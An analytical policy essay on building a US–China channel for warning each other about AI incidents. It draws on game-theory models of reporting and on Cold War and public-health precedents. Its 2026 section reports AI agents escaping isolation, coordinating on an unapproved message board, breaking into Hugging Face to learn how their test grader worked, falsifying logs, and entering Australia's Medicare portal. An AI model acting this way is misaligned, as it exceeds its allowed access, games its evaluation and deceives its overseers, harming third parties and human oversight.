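Threatening to close the channel for good gives states the strongest incentive to report, but carrying out the threat means losing a channel that neither side betrayed. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) studies a similar problem among firms that have agreed to keep output low and prices high. No firm can see what the others produce, and a low price may mean either that one of them cheated or that customers bought less. The firms therefore agree that whenever the market price falls below a trigger price, they will all compete for a fixed time and then cooperate again. In one example, close to estimates for American railways in the 1880s, a price war breaks out about once a year and lasts ten weeks.

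In this equilibrium no firm ever cheats, and they all know that weak demand caused the low price. They still have to fight the price war, because each would start cheating if it expected the others to overlook a low price. Similarly, B may have to respond to a missed report even if it thinks the omission was probably an honest mistake.

Suspending the channel temporarily preserves more of its value than closing it permanently. At δ = 0.95, with honest failures in 10 percent of periods, a 21-period suspension still gives A enough reason to report, and it raises the total value of a working channel to A from about 1.4 to about 1.8. A shorter suspension would preserve more value but would tempt A to conceal. Since an accident could happen during a suspension, B would do better to keep the line open for emergencies and withdraw something else that A values, such as routine technical exchanges.

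The firms in Green and Porter's model all see the same price, so they all know when a price war has begun and why. Rival states often lack such a shared signal. Acemoglu and Wolitzky model two states that take turns moving first. The state that moves second sometimes mistakes a peaceful act for a hostile one. If both states can see the mistake, two peaceful states eventually learn to cooperate. If only the second state sees the apparent hostility, one early mistake can trap them in permanent conflict.

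Suppose each state starts out thinking there is a 20 percent chance that the other is hostile, and misreads 5 percent of peaceful acts as hostile. Peace is worth 1 to each state, mutual hostility 0, and being the only peaceful side −1. A state moving first will stay peaceful if it thinks the chance that the other is hostile is below about 47 percent, so state A starts peacefully. If state B misreads that move, it becomes 83 percent sure that A is hostile and turns hostile itself. A doesn't know that B made a mistake. Even allowing for that possibility, A becomes 72 percent sure that B is hostile, so it turns hostile too.

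Kydd thought that conflicts between two peaceful states should be a small share of all conflicts, especially as information improves. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that this need not hold over time. In another version of their model, each state remembers only the other's latest move and eventually risks peace again, because a long conflict reveals little about who is hostile. With the same numbers, two peaceful states try again every seven periods and spend about 18 percent of periods in conflict. If they misread only 1 percent of peaceful acts, they wait 30 periods, because an act that looks hostile is stronger evidence of hostility when mistakes are rarer. They still spend about 14 percent of periods in conflict.

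B should therefore tell A as soon as it suspects a missed report, describe what it saw, and say how long any response will last. Both states then know about B's suspicion, though B may be unable to describe what it saw without exposing a spy or an intercepted message.

### Intelligence that B can't reveal

*The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019) argues that states often want to reveal intelligence about others' violations of international rules but withhold it to protect their sources and methods. Suppose B learns from a tap on A's networks that a second agent has escaped. Telling A would spare B a loss of 3, but it would probably lead A to find the tap, which is worth 5 to B. B therefore says nothing, and the agent keeps running.

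A confidential intermediary can change that calculation. If B gives the intelligence to an organisation that has a 20 percent chance of exposing the tap, B expects to lose 1 and save 3. B would expect to gain from using any intermediary with less than a 60 percent chance of exposing the tap. Carnegie and Carson (2020), in *Nuclear Proliferation*, make this case for nuclear organisations, arguing that properly equipped ones can analyse and act on sensitive intelligence while protecting it. This role depends on secrecy, whereas scholars have usually valued such organisations for making states more transparent.

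The intermediary has to persuade A without showing A the evidence, so A must trust its judgement. The intermediary could lose that trust by passing on a false accusation. Acton (2014) writes in *International Verification and Intelligence* that arms-control verification depends on sharing intelligence, although sharing creates risks for the agencies that supply it and the organisations that receive it. A and B would need to choose an intermediary before an incident, when neither knows whose secrets it will protect.

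### Reports that bring punishment

B may respond to an honest report with sanctions, or publish it to embarrass A. If that raises A's loss per report from 1 to 2, reporting is worthwhile for A only if δ is at least 0.91, even when B never mistakes an honest failure for concealment. With mistaken closures in 10 percent of periods, reporting is never worthwhile.

Publicising violations can also weaken the rules against them, Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight’s Harsh Glare*, because governments learn how common violations are and feel more threatened by them. Enforcers who understand this publicise violations selectively. Their evidence comes from nuclear non-proliferation, and an accident is not a violation in the same sense. Still, a government that regularly read about a rival's escaped AI agents might well decide to build more agents of its own.

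B could promise not to publish a prompt report or impose sanctions because of it. If this protection reduced A's loss from reporting to 0.5, A would need a δ of only 0.79 at the 10 percent error rate. But a government can't always bind its legislature, its courts or a newspaper that gets hold of the report. An attacker would also want the protection, so B should withdraw it if an investigation finds that somebody in A ordered the break-in. A confidential report is also less credible than a public admission.

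### False alarms and probes

A state that fears punishment for failing to report an incident will report too many. Suppose that acting on a warning does B 1 unit of harm, because it has to disconnect a server, and that acting on a serious one prevents 6 units of harm. B should act if at least one warning in six is serious. If A sends four serious warnings and 16 trivial ones a year, B acts on all of them. If A adds 44 more trivial ones, only 6 percent are serious, and B's duty officers will ignore all 64. The channel is also less valuable to A when B ignores its warnings. If its value falls from 0.2 to 0.1 per period, A needs a δ of at least 0.91 to keep reporting, even if the channel is never closed by mistake.

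Routinely reporting minor incidents can help if those reports go to a separate desk and only urgent ones require B to act. B's officers would learn what A's ordinary reports look like, and could record how often A's urgent ones turned out to be serious. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking". But a habit formed over trivial incidents is weak evidence that a rival will be candid about a serious one, as the gestures that sacrificed little in Yoder and Haynes's experiment suggest.

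A could also send a false warning as a probe, to find out how B responds, including which servers B disconnects and how quickly. Suppose B loses a further 2 from what A learns. B then gains 5 by acting on a genuine warning and loses 3 by acting on a probe, so it should act only if the warning has at least a 37.5 percent chance of being genuine. If B can hide most of its response, reducing the further loss to 0.5, the required chance falls to 23 percent, which makes B more willing to listen.

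Scheduled tests of the line give A one less reason to probe, because A already knows how quickly B's officers answer. B can also send the same acknowledgement to every message, whether or not it intends to act. Neither measure hides a hospital server going offline. A successful test also shows only that the officers answer, and the leaders who decide whether to retaliate may never have used the line.

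### What A's government doesn't know

A's government can't report an incident that a company hasn't told it about. B may find it hard to believe that A's government didn't know, particularly if B watches its own companies closely, and may treat the silence as concealment. Companies' failures to tell the government could account for much of the 10 percent error rate in the reporting game. If these failures occur in more than one period in six, A never gains by reporting at a cost of 1, however patient it is.

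A law that requires companies to report incidents quickly would reduce these failures. Cutting their rate from 10 to 5 percent lowers the required δ from 0.93 to 0.88. The deadline has to be in hours, not the 15 days that California usually allows.

Companies also weigh what they would lose by reporting an incident. If being caught hiding an incident would hurt a company five times as much as reporting it, the company will report only when the chance of being caught is above 20 percent. A's government could lower the penalty for prompt reports, but companies would then have less reason to prevent incidents. The law also can't help when the company hasn't noticed the escape, or when someone outside any company is running a downloaded model.

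Once A has such a law, honest failures to report become rarer, but each remaining one looks more like concealment because B is less willing to believe that A's government didn't know. Similarly, rarer mistakes do more damage in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model. A should therefore tell B in advance which operators the law covers and how long they have to report, so that B can judge whether A's silence has an innocent explanation.

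## What earlier warning agreements between rivals show

Rival governments have had agreements to warn each other about accidents since the Cold War. The older ones don't cover AI, but for each one the governments had to settle what a state must report, what it may keep secret and how its rival can check its reports. A and B would have to settle the same questions.

### The hotline and the duty to report nuclear accidents

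The United States and the Soviet Union both proposed a direct line between leaders during the disarmament talks of the early 1960s. According to *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026), the talks were largely symbolic until the Berlin standoff and the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 turned them into real negotiation. The two governments signed the hotline agreement in June 1963. It didn't oblige either side to report anything. It also gave the receiver no way to check a message, so the receiver had only the sender's word unless it had evidence of its own.

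The hotline between Washington and Moscow was useful in June 1967, during the Six-Day War. Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, in what Israel called a mistake, and President Johnson ordered carrier aircraft to fly toward it. He used the hotline to tell Moscow that the aircraft were only going to investigate, and he did not have to explain what the Liberty had been listening to. Soviet ships were shadowing the American fleet and could watch what the aircraft did.

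The 1971 Accident Measures Agreement added a duty for the United States and the Soviet Union to tell each other about any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that could involve a nuclear detonation. Each must also immediately report unexplained signals on its missile-warning systems or interference with them, and give notice of missile launches that will cross its borders in the other's direction. The United States had proposed notifications, while the Soviet Union had wanted broader terms, including joint action against attacks by third parties and restrictions on submarines. The agreement did not open either side's weapons to inspection. Foreign instruments would probably detect a nuclear explosion but not reveal whether anyone had ordered it. No accidental nuclear detonation is known to have happened in either country, so the most important clause remains untested.

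Missile tests are frequent enough to show whether a reporting duty works. Under a 1988 agreement, each side must give at least 24 hours' notice of every long-range ballistic missile launch, including the planned date, launch area and impact area. The notice gives the precise launch area for a launch from land but only the general area for a launch from a submarine, which helps keep the submarine's position secret. The other side can check the notice against its own radar and satellite data. Alberque and colleagues report no disruptions since the agreement entered into force, and the United States says it still applies.

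In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to a more ambitious plan, a joint centre in Moscow where 16 Americans and 19 Russians would share early-warning data around the clock. Disputes over missile defence, funding, liability and tax kept it from opening. Alberque and colleagues conclude that modest, clearly defined agreements have lasted while broad, intrusive ones have often failed. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security would predict this pattern. However, the joint centre was also tied to a dispute over missile defence that the 1988 agreement had avoided, so its intrusiveness may not have been what stopped it.

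### Rules for rival warships

In 1967 American and Soviet warships collided on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. The damage was slight, but according to *U.S.-China Maritime Confidence Building* (Griffiths, 2010), Gerald Ford, then the House Republican leader, suggested that American captains might be allowed to use their weapons in future. The following year a Soviet bomber making low passes near an American carrier crashed into the sea, killing the bomber's crew.

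The US and Soviet navies signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972. It requires ships to keep clear of each other and bans mock attacks and shining lights at the other side's bridge. The Federation of American Scientists lists three accompanying procedures: three to five days' notice of dangerous activities, reports of incidents through naval attachés, and a yearly meeting.

The agreement leaves a lot secret. A notice gives the place and time of a hazard but, as Alberque and colleagues point out, not what the hazard is. The United States insisted on having no rules for encounters between submarines, according to *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*. Such rules might have required navies to reveal where their submarines were. Reports about surface ships are easy to check because both crews were there, and although the crews may disagree about who was at fault, they rarely disagree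 about whose ship it was.

*The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) reports that incidents between the U.S. and Soviet navies fell from 100 to 40 a year within two years of the two countries' 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. In October 1973 the two countries sent nearly 150 warships to the eastern Mediterranean to support opposite sides in the Yom Kippur War, and their navies had no serious incidents with each other.

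The agreement may not be the only cause of this. *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions* (Redden and Saunders, 2012) describes a marked fall in incidents from late 1968 through 1969, before formal talks had started. Incidents increased again in 1970 with a Soviet exercise involving more than 200 ships. A comparison of the years just before and just after 1972 could therefore reflect the end of an unusually bad period, or the general improvement in relations.

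Periods when relations worsened provide better evidence. In April 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States complained that Soviet ships and aircraft had broken the rules six times in eight days around the USS Harlan County. Two more incidents followed, and the head of the US Navy considered postponing the yearly meeting. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, recounts that a Pentagon lawyer argued against this because the Soviets could have claimed that the Americans had breached the agreement, and because the meeting was where the United States could seek redress. The American delegation went to Moscow but declined the lavish social events outside the city. In the repeated reporting game, B similarly did better to keep its emergency line open and withdraw something else that A valued.

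In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, and the Soviet navy then harassed American and Japanese ships searching for the wreckage. The United States protested through the procedure in the agreement. In the Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016), the American commander in the Pacific recalled that he had told the Soviets to "cut it out" and that they did. The Secretary of the Navy, John Lehman, said in 1983 that the Soviets had stopped patterns of harassment once the Americans raised them, and that American pilots had changed how they approached Soviet bombers after Soviet complaints. Both accounts come from American officials who were proud of the agreement, but they describe specific changes in behaviour that détente can't explain, because it had ended by then.

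The agreement did not stop incidents that a government wanted. In February 1988, two Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ones that had entered Soviet territorial waters in the Black Sea to assert a right of passage. Four months later, the admirals discussed it frankly at their regular meeting and made recommendations. The governments reached a settlement the following year. Russian jets have since made low passes over American destroyers, and in 2017 one flew within 200 yards of the USS Porter at more than 500 knots, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. The two navies still held their yearly meeting in May 2021, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021).

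Winkler's history of these encounters, *Cold War at sea*, finds that the direct channel between the navies was more successful than ordinary diplomacy at changing how the navies behaved. Naval officers could discuss a near-collision as a professional matter without first settling their governments' disagreements. Winkler writes that at the 1980 meeting, the Soviet officers kept pointing out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

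### Chernobyl and the accidents that states may keep to themselves

The reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government did not tell its neighbours. Two days later, radiation alarms went off at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres away. The Swedes found that the contamination had not come from their plant and that the wind had been blowing from the Soviet Union. Moscow admitted the accident on television that evening, in a statement a few sentences long.

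In the earlier calculation of whether A should own up, a state that is likely to be found out does better to report early. After the Chernobyl accident, the Soviet government was almost certain to be found out, but it still kept quiet for two days. Local officials had played down the accident to Moscow, and the habit of secrecy was strong. A state may fail to warn its neighbours even when warning them is plainly in its interest, because the people who could send the warning don't know enough or don't dare.

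The 1986 convention on early notification followed within five months. It now has 136 parties, according to the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*. A government must report accidents at its own facilities and at those of private companies under its jurisdiction. It must keep a contact point open at all hours and, as far as reasonably practicable, answer questions from affected states promptly. It can ask other states to keep the information it provides confidential. But the convention does not provide for inspection of the accident site, and it lets states opt out of binding dispute settlement. In practice, other states check a report with their own radiation monitors.

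The *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* requires states to report accidents involving reactors, fuel, waste and radioactive materials in civilian use, but its list doesn't mention nuclear weapons. Under Article 3, states "may notify" others of accidents outside the list, but don't have to. The nuclear powers offered to fill this gap voluntarily. In a declaration recorded with the convention, Egypt cited their statements that they were ready to report other accidents that might have radiological effects across borders.

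In August 2019 an explosion during a Russian weapons test near the village of Nyonoksa killed at least five people and briefly raised radiation levels in a nearby city. Russia released few details, and in the following days some Russian stations in the network that monitors the nuclear test ban stopped sending data. Whatever the reason, foreign governments had less information than they would have had after a power station accident. An AI agreement with a similar exception for military systems would leave out some of the incidents a rival would be most likely to misread.

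### A notice that never reached the radar crews

On 21 December 1994, Norway's foreign ministry sent embassies in Oslo a notice that scientists would launch three research rockets between 15 January and 10 February. The ministry named the rocket types, gave the coordinates where each stage was likely to fall, and said no reply was necessary. According to EUCOM, the American military command for Europe, the scientists had notified thirty countries, including Russia, but nobody passed the information on to the Russian radar technicians.

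A four-stage Black Brant XII research rocket took off from Norway on 25 January 1995. The Norwegians had launched 607 research rockets since 1962, but this one was much larger and about the size of an American submarine-launched missile. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nuclear Close Calls* (2018) says that a Russian radar crew reported a possible missile to Moscow. Within minutes, President Yeltsin had the briefcase used to order a nuclear strike, and Russian nuclear forces were on alert. Observers soon saw that the rocket was flying away from Russia. Accounts differ widely on how close Yeltsin came to ordering an attack, but the general view is that he could tell there was no threat.

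Norway had told the truth, had no reason to lie, and had withheld little that Russia needed to know. The notice failed because it went to diplomats and didn't reach the radar crews who needed it. It also covered nearly four weeks, so even a crew that had seen it would not have known which day to expect the rocket. An official may have read it without noticing that this rocket was bigger than usual. The 1988 agreement between Moscow and Washington on missile launches handles these problems better, because a notice goes to a staffed centre and covers only four days, but Norway wasn't a party to it.

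In the hospital case with q = 0.6, a fully credible channel is worth 2.4 to B if every warning arrives. If one honest warning in four fails to reach B's leaders, the channel is worth only 1.8, because they will retaliate after those accidents as though A had said nothing. If A sends each warning by two independent routes with the same failure rate, only one warning in 16 gets lost and the channel is worth 2.25. Asking for an acknowledgement would also help, since A could resend the warning if none came.

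### Countries that reported outbreaks

A state that reports a dangerous disease can face travel and trade restrictions even when everybody believes the report. Under the International Health Regulations, a treaty revised in 2005, a government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of assessing that an outbreak may be an international emergency. It must supply details such as laboratory results and the number of cases, but the treaty doesn't explicitly oblige it to share samples of the pathogen. The WHO can also act on reports from other sources and ask the government to confirm them. The treaty limits the travel and trade restrictions other states may impose in response, but nobody can force them to comply.

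During the West African Ebola epidemic of 2013–2016, the WHO advised against general travel bans. Rhymer and Speare reported in its journal in 2017 that 58 of the 187 countries they examined had exceeded or disregarded the WHO's recommendations. Of these, 43 had barred foreign visitors who had recently been in a country with widespread transmission.

South Africa had a similar experience with the Omicron variant of the coronavirus. Its scientists identified the variant quickly, and the country reported it to the WHO on 24 November 2021. Britain announced restrictions on flights from southern Africa the next day, and many European countries followed. From 29 November until the end of December, the United States barred most travellers from eight countries in the region. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that these bans punished the country for its skill in detecting new variants. Dutch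 laboratories later found Omicron in samples taken on 19 November, so the variant was already in Europe when South Africa reported it.

The reporting country loses money and visitors to a travel ban even if the governments imposing it want only to protect their own people, which makes silence more attractive, as in the reporting game. These cases show that honest reporting can cost a country money, but they don't show how many outbreaks governments have concealed for that reason. South Africa reported Omicron anyway, though it could not have kept the variant secret for long once other countries' laboratories were sequencing it. A government whose AI agent has escaped may hope to keep the escape secret for longer.

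### Unanswered calls between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China set up a hotline between their leaders in 1998 and signed a maritime safety agreement the same year. The maritime agreement borrowed much from the 1972 U.S.-Soviet agreement, including private yearly consultations, but left out its system of signals between ships, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. Redden and Saunders call it vaguer than the 1972 agreement. The Americans wanted to use the meetings to work out procedures for ships and aircraft, while the Chinese saw them as a place to discuss broader political and military issues.

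On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane about 70 miles off the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on the island. For the first few hours, senior Chinese officials did not take calls from American officials. China held the crew for 11 days. Griffiths concludes that the 1998 agreement apparently did nothing to prevent or resolve the incident, although the two sides discussed the incident at meetings later that year.

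In early February 2023 a Chinese balloon drifted across the United States. Beijing said it was a civilian weather airship that the wind had blown off course. Washington called it a surveillance balloon and shot it down on 4 February. The American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, immediately asked for a secure call with his Chinese counterpart, but China refused. Its defence ministry said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for talks. The top American general later suggested that high winds had pushed the balloon off course. Beijing may therefore have told the truth about the route, but it was unlikely to be believed while it also denied that the balloon was for spying.

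Better communication lines would not have solved the problem in either case. Redden and Saunders argue that the rules for ships were already adequate, and that China sometimes ignored them deliberately to make American surveillance near its coast riskier. A Chinese officer told his American counterparts that China cared about its people's safety but cared more about national security. A state that benefits from its rival's fear of an accident has less reason to help reduce the danger. Chinese leaders also seemed to think the risk of an incident escalating was limited and manageable.

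Experts disagree about what to do. Griffiths thinks that American and Chinese naval officers need a professional relationship like the one the Americans had with the Soviets. Pedrozo argues against copying the 1972 agreement, partly because a navy-to-navy agreement would not cover the state fishing patrols and civilian boats that carried out most of the Chinese harassment. An AI agreement limited to government systems would leave a similar gap, since companies run many of the agents. China has been selective about warnings. It has agreed to notify Russia of missile launches, and in 2024 it gave the United States notice of a long-range missile test over the Pacific, but it has resisted a formal agreement to do so regularly.

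### What the record can establish

Governments tend to sign these agreements when they are already trying to get along, which may also explain why they behave more calmly afterwards. Redden and Saunders attribute the 1972 agreement to détente, fear of escalation and the growing similarity of the two sides' surveillance. An Air University review of Winkler's book on naval incidents adds that navies can cooperate because of political tension as well as in spite of it. Several agreements followed a frightening event, such as the Cuban crisis or Chernobyl, and in some of these cases things would probably have calmed down even without an agreement.

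Successful warnings are also hard to count, because nothing happens when a warning works and governments keep much of the evidence confidential. Suppose an observer thinks a channel is equally likely to be useless or to halve the chance of a fight after each dangerous incident, from 2 percent to 1 percent. If 50 incidents then pass without a fight, the observer should be only 62 percent confident that the channel works. Rivals have few incidents as serious as the one over Hainan, so decades of peace provide little evidence about whether any single agreement works. Accounts of what officials did in particular incidents, such as those of 1980 and 1983, are more informative, though they come mainly from one side.

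Warnings about AI will probably also be harder to check than those in the older cases. Radioactive dust crosses borders, radars can track rockets, and a ship's crew can see which vessel rammed it. Software can fail inside a company without any sign abroad, and even when an AI agent enters a foreign network, its traces may not identify who ran it. States using the AI channel agreed in 2026 will often receive claims they can't check through their own observations.

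With those limits in mind, the channels can be compared on four conditions that might explain why some did better.

| Channel | Clear duty to report | Specialists in regular contact | Rival can check with its own evidence | Both sides wanted to avoid incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 hotline | No | No | Sometimes | Mostly |
| 1972 naval agreement | Yes | Yes | Usually | Mostly |
| 1988 launch notices | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
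| Norway's 1994 notice | By custom | No | Yes, but only after launch | Yes |
| US–China maritime agreement | Vague | Yes, with interruptions | Usually | Only partly |

The naval agreement and the launch notices have the best records and come closest to meeting all four conditions. Norway's notice didn't reach the radar crews, as it might have if specialists on both sides had been in regular contact. The US–China maritime agreement had regular meetings and covered incidents that both sides could observe, which suggests that these are not enough when one side finds the danger useful. Five cases are too few to show which condition matters most, especially since governments that met one condition tended to meet others too.

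The last condition can change over time. In the 1950s the United States did most of the spying near the other side's coast, and the Soviet Union had little to gain from rules that made that spying safer. By 1970 Soviet ships and aircraft were watching American forces around the world and were just as vulnerable to harassment. Redden and Saunders think this helped persuade Moscow to negotiate. They expected China's interest in restraint to grow too as its navy operated farther from home. Similarly, if only A's agents strayed across borders, B might see little benefit in protecting A from the consequences, but it would have more reason to agree on rules once its own companies' agents were turning up in A's hospitals.

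## The United States–China AI incident channel of 2026

Agents built by the American company OpenAI caused both incidents that made a warning channel look urgent in 2026. From 11 to 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report of August 2026. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported the same month that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the software grading their test worked.

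An OpenAI agent had already broken into a government portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. OpenAI knew about the break-in in August but did not report it to the Australian government until 10 September, 12 weeks after it happened. The incident resembles the hospital case, except that Australia is an American ally and had little reason to suspect an attack. If the agent had entered a Chinese health portal instead, Beijing could have spent those 12 weeks drawing its own conclusions about who had sent it.

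### From a proposal to an agreement

On 20 September the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent suggested the two governments notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events, and that he wanted to move "from opaque to more transparency". The Chinese account, in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), described "candid, in-depth and constructive exchanges" on subjects including AI, but Beijing did not say then whether it accepted the proposal.

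Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week. Late on 25 September, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" and a separate dialogue on risks and benefits, which is due to meet again by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The Chinese government confirmed the agreement on 26 September, and Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) described the channel in Chinese as a "communication channel for AI-related incidents". The White House said both sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but Chinese officials have continued to speak of artificial intelligence.

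In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the channel would let either side promptly warn the other about serious incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also expected the two governments to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, but warned that they should "harbor no illusions about the differences" between them. According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), he described the channel as something the two countries were still setting up.

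Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (2026) reported. Bessent said the next day that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions. The channel would benefit if both governments kept to this agreement, because a warning can prevent retaliation only if somebody reads it before the retaliation begins. However, VOA reported that no written statement after the talks included the understanding. Neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

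Bessent and He led the first session of the dialogue in September. The Taiwanese news site UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the next would take place on 27 November. As of early December, it is unclear whether it was held or whether either government has used the channel. Trump and Xi are expected to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Florida on 14–15 December, according to Dnews' *Ο Τραμπ δεν αναμένει τον Πούτιν στη Σύνοδο των G20 στη Φλόριντα*.

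### Five conditions for a working channel

The models and the earlier agreements suggest five conditions that the channel should meet. The two governments have announced very little about how it will work, so most of these conditions cannot yet be checked.

| Condition | Status in early December 2026 | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| A defined trigger | Unpublished | Washington proposed "national security events", but neither side has announced a threshold |
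| A government that learns of incidents in time | Unmet in the United States, unpublished in China | OpenAI itself learned of the Medicare break-in more than six weeks late |
| Evidence the other side can check | Unpublished | Neither side has announced a way to examine the other's records |
| Protection of sensitive detail | Unpublished | The channel is separate from the wider dialogue, but its rules on content are unknown |
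| A cost for false claims | Unmet, except through damage to relations | Bessent presented a communication channel, not a treaty |

The experts VOA interviewed differ on which incidents would trigger use of the channel. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, thinks a likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan expects the two sides to concentrate on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm. The Medicare break-in would clearly meet Triolo's criterion, but it would meet Chan's only if it had caused such harm.

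Chan's threshold would produce fewer messages, so officials would be less likely to start ignoring them. But B could see an intrusion that hasn't yet done any damage as preparation for an attack, and retaliate before there is any damage to prompt a warning. Triolo's threshold is therefore better at preventing mistaken retaliation, provided minor reports go to a separate desk.

Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution counts both accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks using AI as AI incidents. A government might warn its rival about an attack by criminals, but it is unlikely to report one of its own. It would also be wary of reporting laboratory accidents, since doing so may reveal what the laboratory is building. Sisson thinks word of an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should quickly reach both countries' leaders.

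Triolo says that both governments would need to require their major AI companies to report serious incidents domestically before agreeing on when to notify each other. The two OpenAI cases suggest that even a strict reporting law would not be enough. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI took seven days after the attack ended to find that its own agents were probably responsible, so it could not have disclosed their role earlier. In the hospital case, a credible warning is worth 2.4 to B when q is 0.6, so B should wait seven days for one only if each hour of waiting lowers its payoff by less than about 0.014. Companies also need to watch their agents closely enough to notice an escape while it is happening.

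There is no comparable public record of Chinese AI agents escaping. Chinese companies may have had fewer such incidents or disclosed fewer of them. If most runaway agents come from American companies, the first honest warning will probably go from Washington to Beijing, and Washington has more to gain than Beijing from being believed.

The Hugging Face agents tried to falsify logs, but METR could still count their messages and form a view of their motive. A similar investigation could help to show Beijing that nobody had ordered an attack, but it would have to be much faster, since METR published its findings more than six weeks after the break-in. Beijing might also doubt an American organisation's judgement of an American company, and the more suspicious a government already is, the stronger the evidence must be. A laboratory that both governments had chosen beforehand would be more convincing,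 but neither has said that it wants one.

**Protection of secrets.** Triolo expects the channel's durability to depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. He thinks it would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety institutions or new regulators. These staff would know which details to leave out of a warning, but they would also be good at spotting what the other side had accidentally revealed. Exchanging testing methods, as Bessent hopes to do, would make secrets harder to protect because such methods can also help improve a model. If the same officials handle both these exchanges and incident warnings, they will need to keep them separate. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that it was unclear from public statements who would staff the channel or what would happen after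 an alert.

**A penalty for lying.** Neither country has announced a penalty for a false warning, so a liar would mainly risk damaging relations. That damage could be serious because Bessent and He also lead the trade talks, in which the two countries are negotiating tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction, and a lie exposed at the wrong moment could endanger the deal. If this raised A's total loss from an exposed lie, L, from 20 to 40, B's investigators would need to expose only 20 percent of lies, instead of 40 percent, to make honesty worthwhile for an attacker. But the link to trade also means that a tariff dispute could interrupt the channel even if both sides had been honest about AI.

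### Chip controls and accusations

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department issued a rule restricting Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. It took effect on the day the presidents met. The rule covers certain overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). A person familiar with the Chinese developer Moonshot said the time between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all such access. The US government has long argued that it restricts chips to keep them from helping the Chinese military.

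China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed the rule. Before it came out, China Daily's editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) supported talks on AI risks but argued that the United States was contradicting itself by promoting cooperation while limiting high-technology exports. Beijing wanted to discuss those limits, but US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer had kept them out of the September talks.

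China also sees the bilateral arrangement as only one part of AI governance. Its foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said in September that China was willing to maintain exchanges through an "inter-governmental dialogue on AI and other channels". According to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), he added that the United Nations should be the main channel for global governance. The two governments could still use a direct line for emergencies even if they disagreed with each other's proposals at the UN.

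China Daily has a point about trust, although export controls and accident warnings can coexist in principle. A warning gives China no chips and needn't reveal how an American model works. But if an American agent damaged a Chinese chip factory or AI data centre, Beijing could easily suspect sabotage with the same purpose as the export controls. It might also doubt warnings from the Treasury, which leads the American side of the AI dialogue and wrote the new chip rule with the National Security Council, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

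American companies have their own complaint, which could make Washington less willing to share evidence. In September, Anthropic accused several Chinese developers, including Moonshot and Zhipu, of unauthorized *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a more capable one. OpenAI said it had stopped an attempt to extract its models' protected reasoning and linked part of it to people associated with Moonshot. Moonshot has denied that distillation produced the improvements in its Kimi K3 model. An agent's full log may contain the kind of output a distiller would want, so an American official who believes the accusations will be more reluctant to give one to Beijing, even if it would prove that a break-in was an accident.

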